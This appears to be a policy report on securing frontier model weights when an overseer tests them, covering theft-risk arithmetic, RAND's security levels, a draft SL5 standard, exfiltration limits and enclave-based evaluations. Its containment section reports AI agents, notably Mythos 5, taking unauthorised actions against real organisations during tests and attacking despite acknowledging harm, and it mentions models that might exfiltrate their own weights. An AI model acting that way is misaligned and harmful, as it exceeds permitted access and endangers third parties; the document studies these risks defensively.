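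Comparing the breach records of companies and agencies isn't a fair way to decide which are safer. Federal agencies have to tell Congress about major incidents, which partly explains the long list of government breaches, while a company can often keep quiet about a theft that exposes no customer's personal data. A developer may also never have detected its worst theft.

### What a second copy adds

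An overseer that takes custody of a copy adds to the risk of theft, because the developer still has its own copy and a thief now has two places to try. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of theft in a year is 10 per cent at the developer and 5 per cent at the agency, and that the two are independent. The chance that both copies stay safe is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5 per cent, so the chance of at least one theft is 14.5 per cent. The agency adds 4.5 percentage points instead of 5 because in some years thieves would succeed at both places, and the second theft makes little difference.

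Nobody knows the true figures, and those below are no better founded. They are useful for seeing which assumptions matter.

| Illustrative case | Developer's risk | Agency's risk | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer only | 10% | None | 10% |
| Independent risks | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |
| One shared flaw accounts for 3 points of each risk | 10% | 5% | 11.9% |
| Better-defended agency | 10% | 1% | 10.9% |
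| Better-defended developer | 2% | 5% | 6.9% |
| The agency's connection weakens the developer | 12% | 5% | 16.4% |
| Five governments, each with a copy | 10% | 5% each | 30.4% |

If the developer and the agency rely on the same cloud company, some thefts at the agency would happen in years when the developer lost the model anyway. The second copy then adds less risk, provided the 10 and 5 per cent figures already include the shared flaw. If the shared supplier adds a new 3 per cent risk to those figures, the total rises to 17.1 per cent. This added risk is a realistic worry, since the SolarWinds and Microsoft breaches described above each gave intruders a way into many organisations at once.

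An excellent agency can keep its own addition to the risk small, but it can't bring the total below the developer's own 10 per cent. The agency's copy matters most where the developer is already well defended. In the fifth row, the agency more than triples a risk that was only 2 per cent, and most of the developer's security spending no longer protects the model as intended. The better a developer's defences, therefore, the stronger its case for refusing to let the agency hold a copy.

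The sixth row is close to what the banks feared, that a connection to the overseer could endanger their own systems. This has happened to telephone companies. In 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW, investigators concluded that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, had broken into telecom networks, including the systems that companies use to answer court-ordered wiretap requests. An overseer that tests a model remotely also needs a channel into the developer's systems. Avoiding a second copy removes most of the agency's 5 per cent risk of theft, but the developer has to make sure the channel doesn't add as much to its own 10 per cent risk.

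The risk of theft depends heavily on how long the agency keeps its copy. At a steady 5 per cent a year, the risk over the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows is about 0.4 per cent. Over three years, the combined risk in the second row reaches 37.5 per cent, compared with 27.1 per cent for the developer alone. Promptly deleting the copy and its backups is probably the cheapest protection an overseer can offer. The risk may not be steady, however. Moving the file and setting up a new system create extra opportunities for theft, so those 30 days could carry more than a twelfth of a year's risk.

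These calculations assume that every theft is equally harmful. The agency's copy may be more dangerous than the developer's if it has no safeguards or if the agency receives it before release. If one agency stores models from five developers together, an intruder could steal all of them in a single breach, which gives foreign intelligence services more reason to try to break in.

### Keeping the model in

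An overseer also has to stop the model it is testing from harming people outside. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a routine exercise in July 2026 that tested how well seven models could carry out cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents (models working through a task by themselves) took 19 actions in all against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

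To measure what the models could do under realistic conditions, AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The models had not escaped. AISI had also set up some tasks wrongly, which made them look impossible to solve within the rules. But in some runs the agent broke the rules even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

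The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, when general monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test machine. The team stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. The alert came late because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, which it has since added.

Developers have been slower in at least one case. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medicine spending got into non-public files on an Australian government statistics portal (TechSpot, *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system*, 2026). OpenAI said it learned of this only in August. It told the government on 10 September by emailing a general mailbox, and the message took another five days to reach the country's cyber security centre (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). The Australian government had evidently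 not noticed the intrusion either.

Choosing a better-behaved model would not fully solve the problem. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed similar results. AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

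AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months while it tightened internet access and added live monitoring, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finished its testing framework only weeks after rogue agents had breached companies. Whether that framework includes any rules on containment is not public.

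There is no sign that any weights were at risk in the British incident. An overseer needs this kind of containment even if it only has an account on the developer's servers. If it holds a copy of the weights, containing the model also helps prevent theft, because either an intruder or the model itself could send the weights out through an open internet connection on a machine that can reach them.

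## What a facility able to hold frontier weights requires

An overseer that wants its own copy of a model has to decide which attackers to keep out. Disconnecting the machine from the internet stops most criminals, but a foreign intelligence service can also bribe an employee, tamper with a chip before delivery or pick up the faint radio signals that computers give off. The usual scale for matching defences to attackers comes from RAND's study of model weights (2024).

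### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from government and frontier developers, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They range from guessing passwords and exploiting outdated software to extortion, armed break-ins and military takeover. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them somewhere. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give its owner full remote control of a device. Another is to look for an additional, less secure copy of the data, and an overseer's copy would be one if the overseer guarded it less well than the developer does.

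The experts then estimated how likely five classes of attacker were to succeed with each method against a typical technology company. Eight of the methods were probably feasible only for states. RAND defined a security level to match each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
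| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access, software that lets staff use weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

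Each level includes the requirements of every level below it. Extra spending on one kind of defence doesn't make up for a gap in another. For example, even the best encryption won't protect the weights if an employee with access takes a bribe.

The levels are based on expert judgement and known attacks rather than tests of real facilities. The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

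### Where developers are now

Outsiders can only estimate which level a developer has reached, because companies keep the details of their defences secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who adapted the scale to algorithmic insights in 2026, think most frontier developers might already have the measures for the lower levels. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced protections roughly equivalent to SL3, designed to stop criminal groups and ordinary insiders but not state operations aimed specifically at the company.

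*Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which would fail RAND's test for SL2. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy institute IAPS, concludes that AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. It also notes that builders sometimes can't add security features later, so they have to include them from the start.

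The best guess is therefore that leading developers are around SL2 or SL3, though this varies between companies and perhaps between offices of the same company. An overseer that matched their security would still be vulnerable to the foreign intelligence services that most want the weights.

### The draft standard for SL5

The most detailed public plan for stopping those services is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from March 2026 by members of the SL5 Task Force. This non-profit group works with security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators, and wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

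The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. They can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation, and can use infrastructure and access their state has built up over decades. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft for developers, but an overseer holding the same weights would attract the same attacker.

The outermost layer is the building, for which the draft adapts the US government's rules for SCIFs, the rooms in which officials handle highly classified material. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous, soundproofed barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through a mantrap, a space between two interlocking doors that stops anyone from slipping in behind an authorised person. Shielding keeps radio signals inside, and equipment on the power supply prevents eavesdroppers from inferring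 the computers' activity from their electricity use. Nobody may bring in a wireless device. The racks that run the most sensitive models need their own shielding, partly because an advanced model might learn to send messages through its electromagnetic emissions.

The network inside has no connection to the outside world. It can link several sites, but each needs the same kind of building. Traffic between them must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data.

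The weights are in a smaller, isolated part of this network called a weight enclave. (This is different from a secure enclave, which is a protected area within a chip.) Running a model, fine-tuning it and inspecting its internals take place there. Only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed can run in the weight enclave, and the draft bans interactive coding, in which a researcher types commands and sees the results immediately. People elsewhere on the isolated network can still send the model questions through an API.

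An overseer could easily run a set of hacking exercises through that API. Studying activations would be slower, because researchers usually revise their code after each result, and in a weight enclave every change would need testing and a new signature. An overseer would have only 30 days to examine a covered frontier model under Executive Order 14409, so it would have to get most of its tools approved before the model arrived.

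Incoming data needs checking too. All of it first goes to a separate staging area, where software screens it for material that could manipulate an AI system, including jailbreaks, and people review what the software flags. Because an overseer's test questions deliberately include jailbreaks, the overseer would need a special procedure for letting them in, and an attacker could try to use that procedure to get a malicious file through.

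The draft also sorts staff into five levels of vetting. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure area without an escort. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and two people must approve any critical operation on the weights. Under these rules, an insider who wanted to copy a model, as Snowden and Manning copied documents, would probably need an accomplice or an inattentive colleague.

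The last layer is the AI chip. The chip has to prove its identity and show which code it is running, keep the rest of the computer out of its memory, encrypt whatever it sends to other chips, and resist tampering. The buyer tests a sample of chips before accepting a delivery. Current products don't meet all these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for some of their protection, and commercial chipmakers don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. Chipmakers have to design such features in years ahead, and an overseer that buys a few racks will have little influence over the design.

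### What the draft leaves unsolved

Thiergart and colleagues single out three open problems:

- Private employers may be unable to vet staff well enough to keep out a foreign state's recruits.
- Nobody can yet reliably detect data that a sophisticated attacker has designed to manipulate an AI system.
- Long-distance links between sites may be impossible to secure against states, even with several encryption devices.

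They also don't know whether suitable chips will be available in time, or whether a company's certification of its own building means much. They recognise that a model might try to steal its own weights, but this version has no measures specifically against that. This gap matters more to an overseer than to most users, because an overseer often tests models without their safeguards.

A government has some advantages over a company in protecting weights. It can run full background checks, accredit the building independently and use encryption devices that the NSA certifies for classified data. It could also avoid long-distance links by keeping everything at one site. But it is no better at detecting malicious data, and it buys its AI chips from the same manufacturers.

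### Limiting how fast data can leave

If all these defences fail, the draft relies on hardware that limits how fast data can leave the weight enclave, even if nobody has noticed the intruder.

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a 1-terabyte file, or 8 trillion bits. Copying the whole file out takes 8,000 seconds (about 2.2 hours) at 1 gigabit per second, and 8 million seconds (about 93 days) at 1 megabit per second. The table repeats this calculation for other illustrative file sizes and for a much stricter limit on transfer speed.

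| What the thief sends | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 10 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion weights, 8 bits each | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 25 years |
| The same model, 4 bits per weight | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days | 13 years |
| The same model, 2 bits per weight | 250 gigabytes | 33 minutes | 23 days | 6 years |
| A small model: 20 billion weights, 4 bits each | 10 gigabytes | 80 seconds | 22 hours | 93 days |
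| Code for a training pipeline | 2 megabytes | Under a second | 16 seconds | 27 minutes |

Compression weakens the defence because a thief can shrink the file before sending it. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the sending time, often with little loss of quality, and a thief who will accept a worse model can go down to 2 bits. At 1 megabit per second, the thief could send only about a third of the original file in the 30 days that the executive order allows, but could send the whole 2-bit version in 23 days. The rule on signed code should prevent the thief from running compression software inside the weight enclave, but the speed limit is meant for cases in which such rules have already failed.

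A slow leak is harder to notice, because software that looks for sudden large transfers might never raise an alarm. An intruder who hid the data among ordinary test results and used only a tenth of the allowance would need about two and a half years to send the 1-terabyte file. The overseer can compare the total volume of outgoing data with what its testers needed, and can delete the model promptly. If it deleted the model after 30 days, the intruder would have about 3 per cent of the file.

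The draft also assumes that the model is much larger than the output people need from it, and calls for other controls where it isn't. The assumption is safe for ordinary text. A token takes about 32 bits, so even 10 kilobits per second would carry around 300 tokens a second, enough for several testers to read answers as the model writes them.

The assumption fails for some white-box tests. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 activations per token, stored at two bytes each. A full record is 2 megabytes per token, which takes 16 seconds to send at 1 megabit per second. Sending the record for a 1,000-token answer would take more than four hours. Testers would have to analyse activations inside the weight enclave and send out only the results.

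Thiergart and colleagues recommend this kind of processing, and suggest that developers could also remove a model's written reasoning from its answers before the answers leave the facility. Testers would often want to keep the reasoning, since it can show how a model arrived at a dangerous answer. But the speed limit would do little to stop a thief from collecting the reasoning for distillation, because up to 2.7 billion tokens could leave every day at 1 megabit per second.

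The experts RAND consulted in 2024 argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt it. Both views seem partly right, because a strict limit hardly affects testers who need only text but greatly hinders those who need to study the model's internals elsewhere. The 2026 draft doesn't recommend a particular speed.

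### A data centre that only runs finished models

A newer design avoids some of these difficulties by limiting the facility to inference, which means running models that are already trained. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes SL5 facilities of this kind and says organisations could build them today with proven technology. This differs strikingly from RAND's view in 2024, and the narrower purpose probably explains much of the change.

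The design divides the facility into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. Engineers leave out every feature the facility doesn't need and use mathematical proofs to check that the most important components behave as intended. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but not for general use.

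Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, made similar choices in a design exercise. They listed the losses they wanted to prevent, then cut unnecessary steps and features. Their design is a custom-built centre with fixed software, no networking, few people on site and tight control over anything that enters. Its users must accept delays and interruptions. They saw limited promise in the more common approach of adding controls to a general-purpose data centre.

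An inference centre would suit an overseer that wants to put the same questions to every new model. Staff could load the questions, run the model and collect the answers later. The centre could also run longer exercises, in which a model attacks a practice network, if the designers put that network inside the facility. The designers could also arrange for the model to output log-probabilities.

Fine-tuning is a poor fit because it changes the weights and requires training software. Exploratory work on a model's internals is also a poor fit because researchers don't know in advance which code they will need. The designers could install a standard fine-tuning routine and a fixed set of inspection tools, which would cover the tests an overseer repeats on every model. But when a model did something unexpected, investigators would want tools that weren't installed.

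Frequent deliveries would also be a problem, because each one is another chance for an attacker to get something into the building. A military user might keep one model for a year, while an overseer may receive several new models a year from each of several developers.

An overseer could use an inference centre for routine tests of the most dangerous models and do its deeper work in something closer to a weight enclave. It would then have to protect two facilities, and if both held the same model, there would be another copy that could be stolen. An overseer that can afford only one facility and expects to fine-tune and inspect models should probably choose the weight enclave.

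### NIST's draft and the June memorandum

Federal guidance on securing AI data centres is at an early stage. In July 2026 NIST released a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) for public comment, which CAISI helped to write.

The draft, SP 800-239, compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. It divides an AI data centre into four zones for computing, data storage, user access and administration. The user access zone, where an overseer's testers would log in, handles much more activity than it does on a scientific supercomputer. According to a law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the draft recommends encryption, strict login controls, monitoring of model inputs and outputs, and sometimes air-gapping.

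Guo and Tomlinson's draft covers only the computing environment. A separate initiative will cover the building, power and cooling, supply chain and staff. They describe the draft as groundwork for later guidelines, and its comment period ended on 25 September. An agency couldn't yet use it as a specification for a facility to hold weights.

Older security standards don't fully fill the gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* examines how well several of them fit a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. It warns that other kinds of ownership and use make the problem much more complicated. An overseer's facility would be one of these complicated cases, because it would have to hold models from competing developers and keep them apart.

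The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, comes closer to ordering a suitable building. It gave officials 90 days, until September, to produce a plan for giving national security agencies enough computing power. The plan should include new high-security AI computing facilities and a test range for AI, if Congress provides the money. The memorandum also set a 120-day deadline, in October, for basic AI security practices and standard testing methods.

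Another clause directs agencies to help willing companies protect their AI systems, including by vetting staff. This could reduce the draft SL5 standard's problem with private background checks.

It is unclear whether CAISI would benefit from the new facilities. The memorandum's long list of addressees omits the Commerce Secretary, who is responsible for CAISI. The memorandum covers agencies that serve "a national security role", and CAISI could argue that testing models for dangerous capabilities is such a role, but it would still have to ask the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department for space.

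Sharing a facility could also create a conflict over who controls the copy. The memorandum is meant to prevent any company from disabling an AI system that national security staff depend on. But a developer lending a model for a safety test would want the power to switch off the copy or delete it when the test is over. CAISI would need separate terms for test copies, even if they ran on the same machines as the models the agencies use every day.

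### What the government already has

The United States already has many accredited secure buildings and people with clearances, but suitable AI hardware inside those buildings is much scarcer. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times report from May, describes a shortage of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips on classified networks that had kept the CIA, the NSA and other agencies from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT. Those versions need Grace Blackwell chips, while Anthropic's Mythos could run on the previous generation, though less efficiently.

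The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion, which Congress still had to pass, and moved $800 million from elsewhere in the budget to get computing capacity sooner. Money alone wouldn't provide that capacity quickly, because the chips need a great deal of electricity and special liquid cooling, and companies can't easily convert an ordinary data centre to classified work.

Since then, companies have announced several projects that should help:

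- In June, Amazon's cloud division launched a service for companies' classified work and offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits, according to Konkel (2026), in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*.
- In July, CoreWeave and Leidos said they would run an AI cloud in SCIF-accredited data centres for intelligence and defence customers, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*.
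- In August, Amazon and Nvidia expanded a partnership that is to supply federal "AI factories" with 100,000 chips, according to Edwards (2026), in *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*.

An overseer needs far fewer chips than an intelligence agency with thousands of users. A single server with eight chips, each with roughly 200 gigabytes of memory, could hold a 1-terabyte model and have some memory left to run it. Large batches of tests would take more servers, and fine-tuning would take even more, but neither would need a whole data centre. The main difficulty is getting suitable chips into an accredited room with enough power and cooling while agencies with bigger budgets want the same chips.

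Accreditation for classified material doesn't amount to SL5 either. RAND's benchmark for SL5 includes protection equivalent to that for top-secret compartmented information, among many other requirements. A SCIF built for reading documents may have no limit on outgoing data, no rule that only signed code may run, and no way to check what an AI chip is doing. A commercial cloud inside a SCIF also brings in a contractor's staff and software, which the overseer has to check too.

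### Why know-how is harder to guard

A facility of this kind does little to protect algorithmic insights. Most people who work with a model never need to copy its weights, so an organisation can lock the weights away in one place. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain, insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A limit on data transfer speed that makes a 1-terabyte model take three months to copy out would let the code for a training pipeline through in 16 seconds.

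Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights and define five levels of protection, which add to RAND's levels for weights. The experts they consulted thought that even amateurs had a good chance of success with methods that exploit people and sloppy procedures, which technical controls alone can't prevent. For an overseer, this risk extends to officials who read an inspector's report or attend a briefing without ever entering the secure building.

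The main defence is to divide the information so that few people know all of it. At the highest levels, an organisation would also need shielded offices and government-style vetting, and would have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to interfere with daily work more than protecting weights does, because they affect everyone who knows something useful.

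Dividing the information also makes inspection less effective. An inspector who sees only the training data may not realise that it becomes dangerous when combined with a new training method that a colleague is studying in another room. Someone has to put the two together to judge the risk, and that person then knows enough to be worth recruiting. An overseer can keep the number of such people small, but can't reduce it to zero without learning less than it set out to.

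## How a model can be tested without handing it over

An overseer that never takes a copy of the weights doesn't need a secure building to store them. It can use a richer interface to a model on the developer's servers, or send inspectors to the developer's offices. It can also have the model and the overseer's secret test questions placed together in a secure enclave, or ask for a cryptographic proof that a particular model gave a particular answer. Each method protects different secrets, so an overseer may need several for one model.

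| Method | What the overseer supplies | What it gets back | Whom it has to trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer interface | Prompts, training examples, requests for measurements | Answers and internal measurements | The developer | The developer can see every test |
| On-site inspection | People | A report | The developer's staff and records | Inspectors remember what they read |
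| Secure enclave | Secret questions and test code | Answers or scores | The chipmaker, and anyone who can touch the machine | The largest models don't yet fit |
| Cryptographic proof | A prompt | An answer and a proof of which model gave it | The proof software | The developer still sees the prompt |

### A richer interface

Ordinary customers send a model text and get text back. A richer interface also lets testers request other operations, such as calculating the probability that the model gives an exact answer or training a copy of the model on 2,000 examples. The developer's servers run these operations and keep any retrained copy. Testers get only a name for the copy, which they use to send it questions.

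Suppose an overseer suspects that a model knows a lot about pathogens but has learned to refuse questions about them. Testers upload harmless examples of full, helpful answers, and the servers fine-tune a copy of the model on these examples. The testers then ask the copy the dangerous questions. The overseer can learn what a thief could get out of the weights without receiving them.

Testers can study a model's activations more safely by sending a small analysis program, called a probe, to the developer's servers than by downloading the activations. The probe might return a single score for how closely the activations resemble those the model produces when it lies. A malicious program could write pieces of the weights into its output, so the developer has to review each program or offer testers a fixed set of operations.

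Charnock and colleagues report that frontier developers have already let outside evaluators fine-tune models on their own data, change some sampling settings and read log-probabilities. As of January 2026, they had found no case of outside evaluators using white-box methods on a closed model.

The developer has to trust testers to keep their accounts secure and not to misuse an unrestricted model. The overseer has to trust the developer more, because every prompt passes through the developer's servers and the overseer can't tell from a reply which model produced it.

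### Inspectors on site

An interface to the model reveals little about how the developer trained it or who decided to release it. To find that out, inspectors can read records in a controlled room, interview staff and run tests on the company's machines, then leave with a report. Brundage and colleagues recommend clean rooms and clean teams, which companies already use in mergers. A clean room is an isolated physical or digital space for studying sensitive material. Members of a clean team may read the material but take no part in decisions where knowing it would create a conflict of interest.

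An overseer's clean team could read the full training recipe and answer narrower questions from colleagues, such as whether material on a certain group of viruses got past the data filters. Those colleagues could then judge the risk without learning the recipe. Brundage et al. also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material too sensitive to show people directly. The inspectors would then need some reason to trust the AI system, which might well be the developer's own.

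The developer can give inspectors monitored laptops, which makes copying harder. But the developer would also see what the inspectors searched for. An overseer that wants to keep its suspicions private should ask for whole sets of records instead of searching for a few names.

Inspectors can also miss a system that the company hasn't disclosed. For the most demanding audits, Brundage and colleagues propose comparing the company's use of computing power with the models it has disclosed. If a data centre did far more work than those models would have needed, the company may have trained another one. They would also have auditors sample logs at random, protect whistleblowers and count it against a company when it refuses access without a good reason.

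Someone has to check the final report for secrets, but a company with a veto could also remove criticism. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Export controls may also restrict what inspectors who are foreign nationals can see, which could affect UK AISI's work at an American laboratory.

### How a secure enclave works

An enclave can hold the developer's weights and the overseer's questions at the same time without showing either side the other's secret. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a process that works roughly as follows:

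1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. Someone who reads the memory from outside sees only scrambled data.
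3. As each layer of software loads, the layer below it calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes.
4. Each side sends the enclave a random number. The enclave answers with an attestation, a signed report containing the hashes, that number and a new public key. The random number shows that nobody has replayed an old report.
5. Each side compares the hashes with the ones it expects, which it can calculate by building the software from published source code. If they match, the developer sends the weights and the overseer sends the questions, both encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
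6. Both sides approve the test code. The enclave runs it and sends the results only to the recipients they agreed on. When the enclave shuts down, it destroys the memory key.

Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether it is harmless. The developer's code could copy the questions out, and the overseer's code could hide pieces of the weights in the results. Each side could check for this by reading all of the other's code, but that code may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues would let each side black out parts of its code if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only operations on an approved list. The list would include multiplying two arrays of numbers, for example, but not sending data over a network.

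With this design, the developer and the overseer don't have to rely on each other's promises. Both still have to trust the chipmaker, which writes the lowest layer of software and doesn't publish it. They also have to assume that the chipmaker and the company operating the machine won't work together against them.

### The trial by OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for analysing data without seeing it, tried this method with UK AISI and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they wanted to see whether two organisations could agree on and run a test involving secrets from both sides. They weren't trying to measure a model's dangers or how well the hardware resists attack.

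The trial used no secret material. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI published in 2019, stood in for one of Anthropic's models. Five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, stood in for AISI's confidential data. The enclave ran on an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 AI chip in Microsoft's cloud.

Each organisation kept its real material on its own server and provided a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the test using the mock versions. Both organisations reviewed the code and the rules for using it, and signed their approval. The servers then sent the real model and questions to the enclave, which ran the test, returned the results to the researcher and shut down.

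AISI could not see the model's weights, and Anthropic could not see the questions. However, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) points out that Anthropic could read AISI's evaluation code, which may show what a test is looking for. The outside researcher could also see the model's full architecture. This didn't matter for GPT-2, but with a current model it would have revealed a valuable secret.

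Beers and Toner say the evaluation took under two hours once the model and data were in the enclave. OpenMined reports a shorter time of 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest writing the test and agreeing on it, which would probably take much longer with a valuable model and real secrets.

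Scaling up would require clusters of chips that work together as one enclave, and a way to schedule the work and share its cost. An eavesdropper might learn something about a model from the timing of messages between the chips, so researchers would need to close that leak too. OpenMined also wanted to hide the architecture and to give participants a simple sign that the checks had passed, like the padlock in a web browser. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone involved still had to be online at the same time.

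In March 2026, the US government's CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined. They will study ways to test AI systems when the model or the questions must stay confidential, including for national security (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026).

### A later test with real secrets

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced tests in which both Google and the testers had information to protect (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts from the benchmarking group MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a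 proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or responses.

The arrangement still required considerable trust in Google. Rewriting the model's software with only open-source components would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all the code. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system exactly to check its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. As the model's developer, Google had the most reason to read the questions, and it also ran the cloud and part of the checking process, which weakens the guarantee. Nothing suggests that Google read them, but a government with classified questions should want someone else to host the enclave.

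Model size remains the largest technical obstacle. The Google test used one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and holding a 1-terabyte model would take at least 13 such chips. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes a similar system on Amazon's cloud, noted that enclaves on AI chips did not yet support several chips at once. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting on verifying AI development, still described enclaves as generally impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Newer hardware may help. Google Cloud says it uses the confidential-computing features of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to run a private AI service for Apple. Speed is a smaller problem, at least on one chip, where the protection slows computation by less than 5 per cent.

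### Cryptographic proofs of an answer

An overseer can use a cryptographic proof to check which model produced an answer, without relying on special hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint of the weights. The overseer sends a prompt and, if the model's output is partly random, a number that fixes the random choices. The developer returns the answer with a proof that the committed weights produce it from that prompt. The overseer's computer checks the proof without the weights.

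Checking a calculation can take less work than repeating it. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, gives *C*. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps. The checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, *r*, and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes about 3*n*<sup>2</sup> steps. For tables with 10,000 rows, that is more than 3,000 times less work, and a wrong *C* will almost certainly produce a mismatch. Proofs for language models extend this idea to every step of the computation, and the overseer uses the commitment in place of the tables it isn't allowed to see.

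Producing the proof is the step that takes the most computation. The table compares four systems. The figures for Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), those for zkLLM, a 2024 system, from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and those for a sampled proof from *Seal, Then Sample* (2026).

| System | Size of model | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
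|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion weights | A complete run of the model | 388 seconds |
| Sampled proof | 70 billion | 5 of 163 parts of the computation, for a text of up to 8 tokens | 21 minutes, plus about 13 hours to run the model |
| Sable | 32 billion | Every token of a 4,096-token text | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve | 401 billion | Usually the single token that follows a 1,024-token text | About 9 seconds |

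FlashProve handles the largest model in the table, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which uses only about 16 billion of its weights for any one token. Sable handles a smaller model but proves whole answers. Each of Sable's 4,096-token proofs costs about 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. At that rate, proving the answers to 1,000 test questions would take one chip 26 hours and cost about $64, which an overseer could easily afford.

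Checking only a sample of the parts allows a bigger model to be tested, but gives a weaker guarantee. A developer that substituted an entirely different model would fail on nearly any part the overseer checked. If the developer had changed only one of the 163 parts, checking five at random would find the change about 3 per cent of the time.

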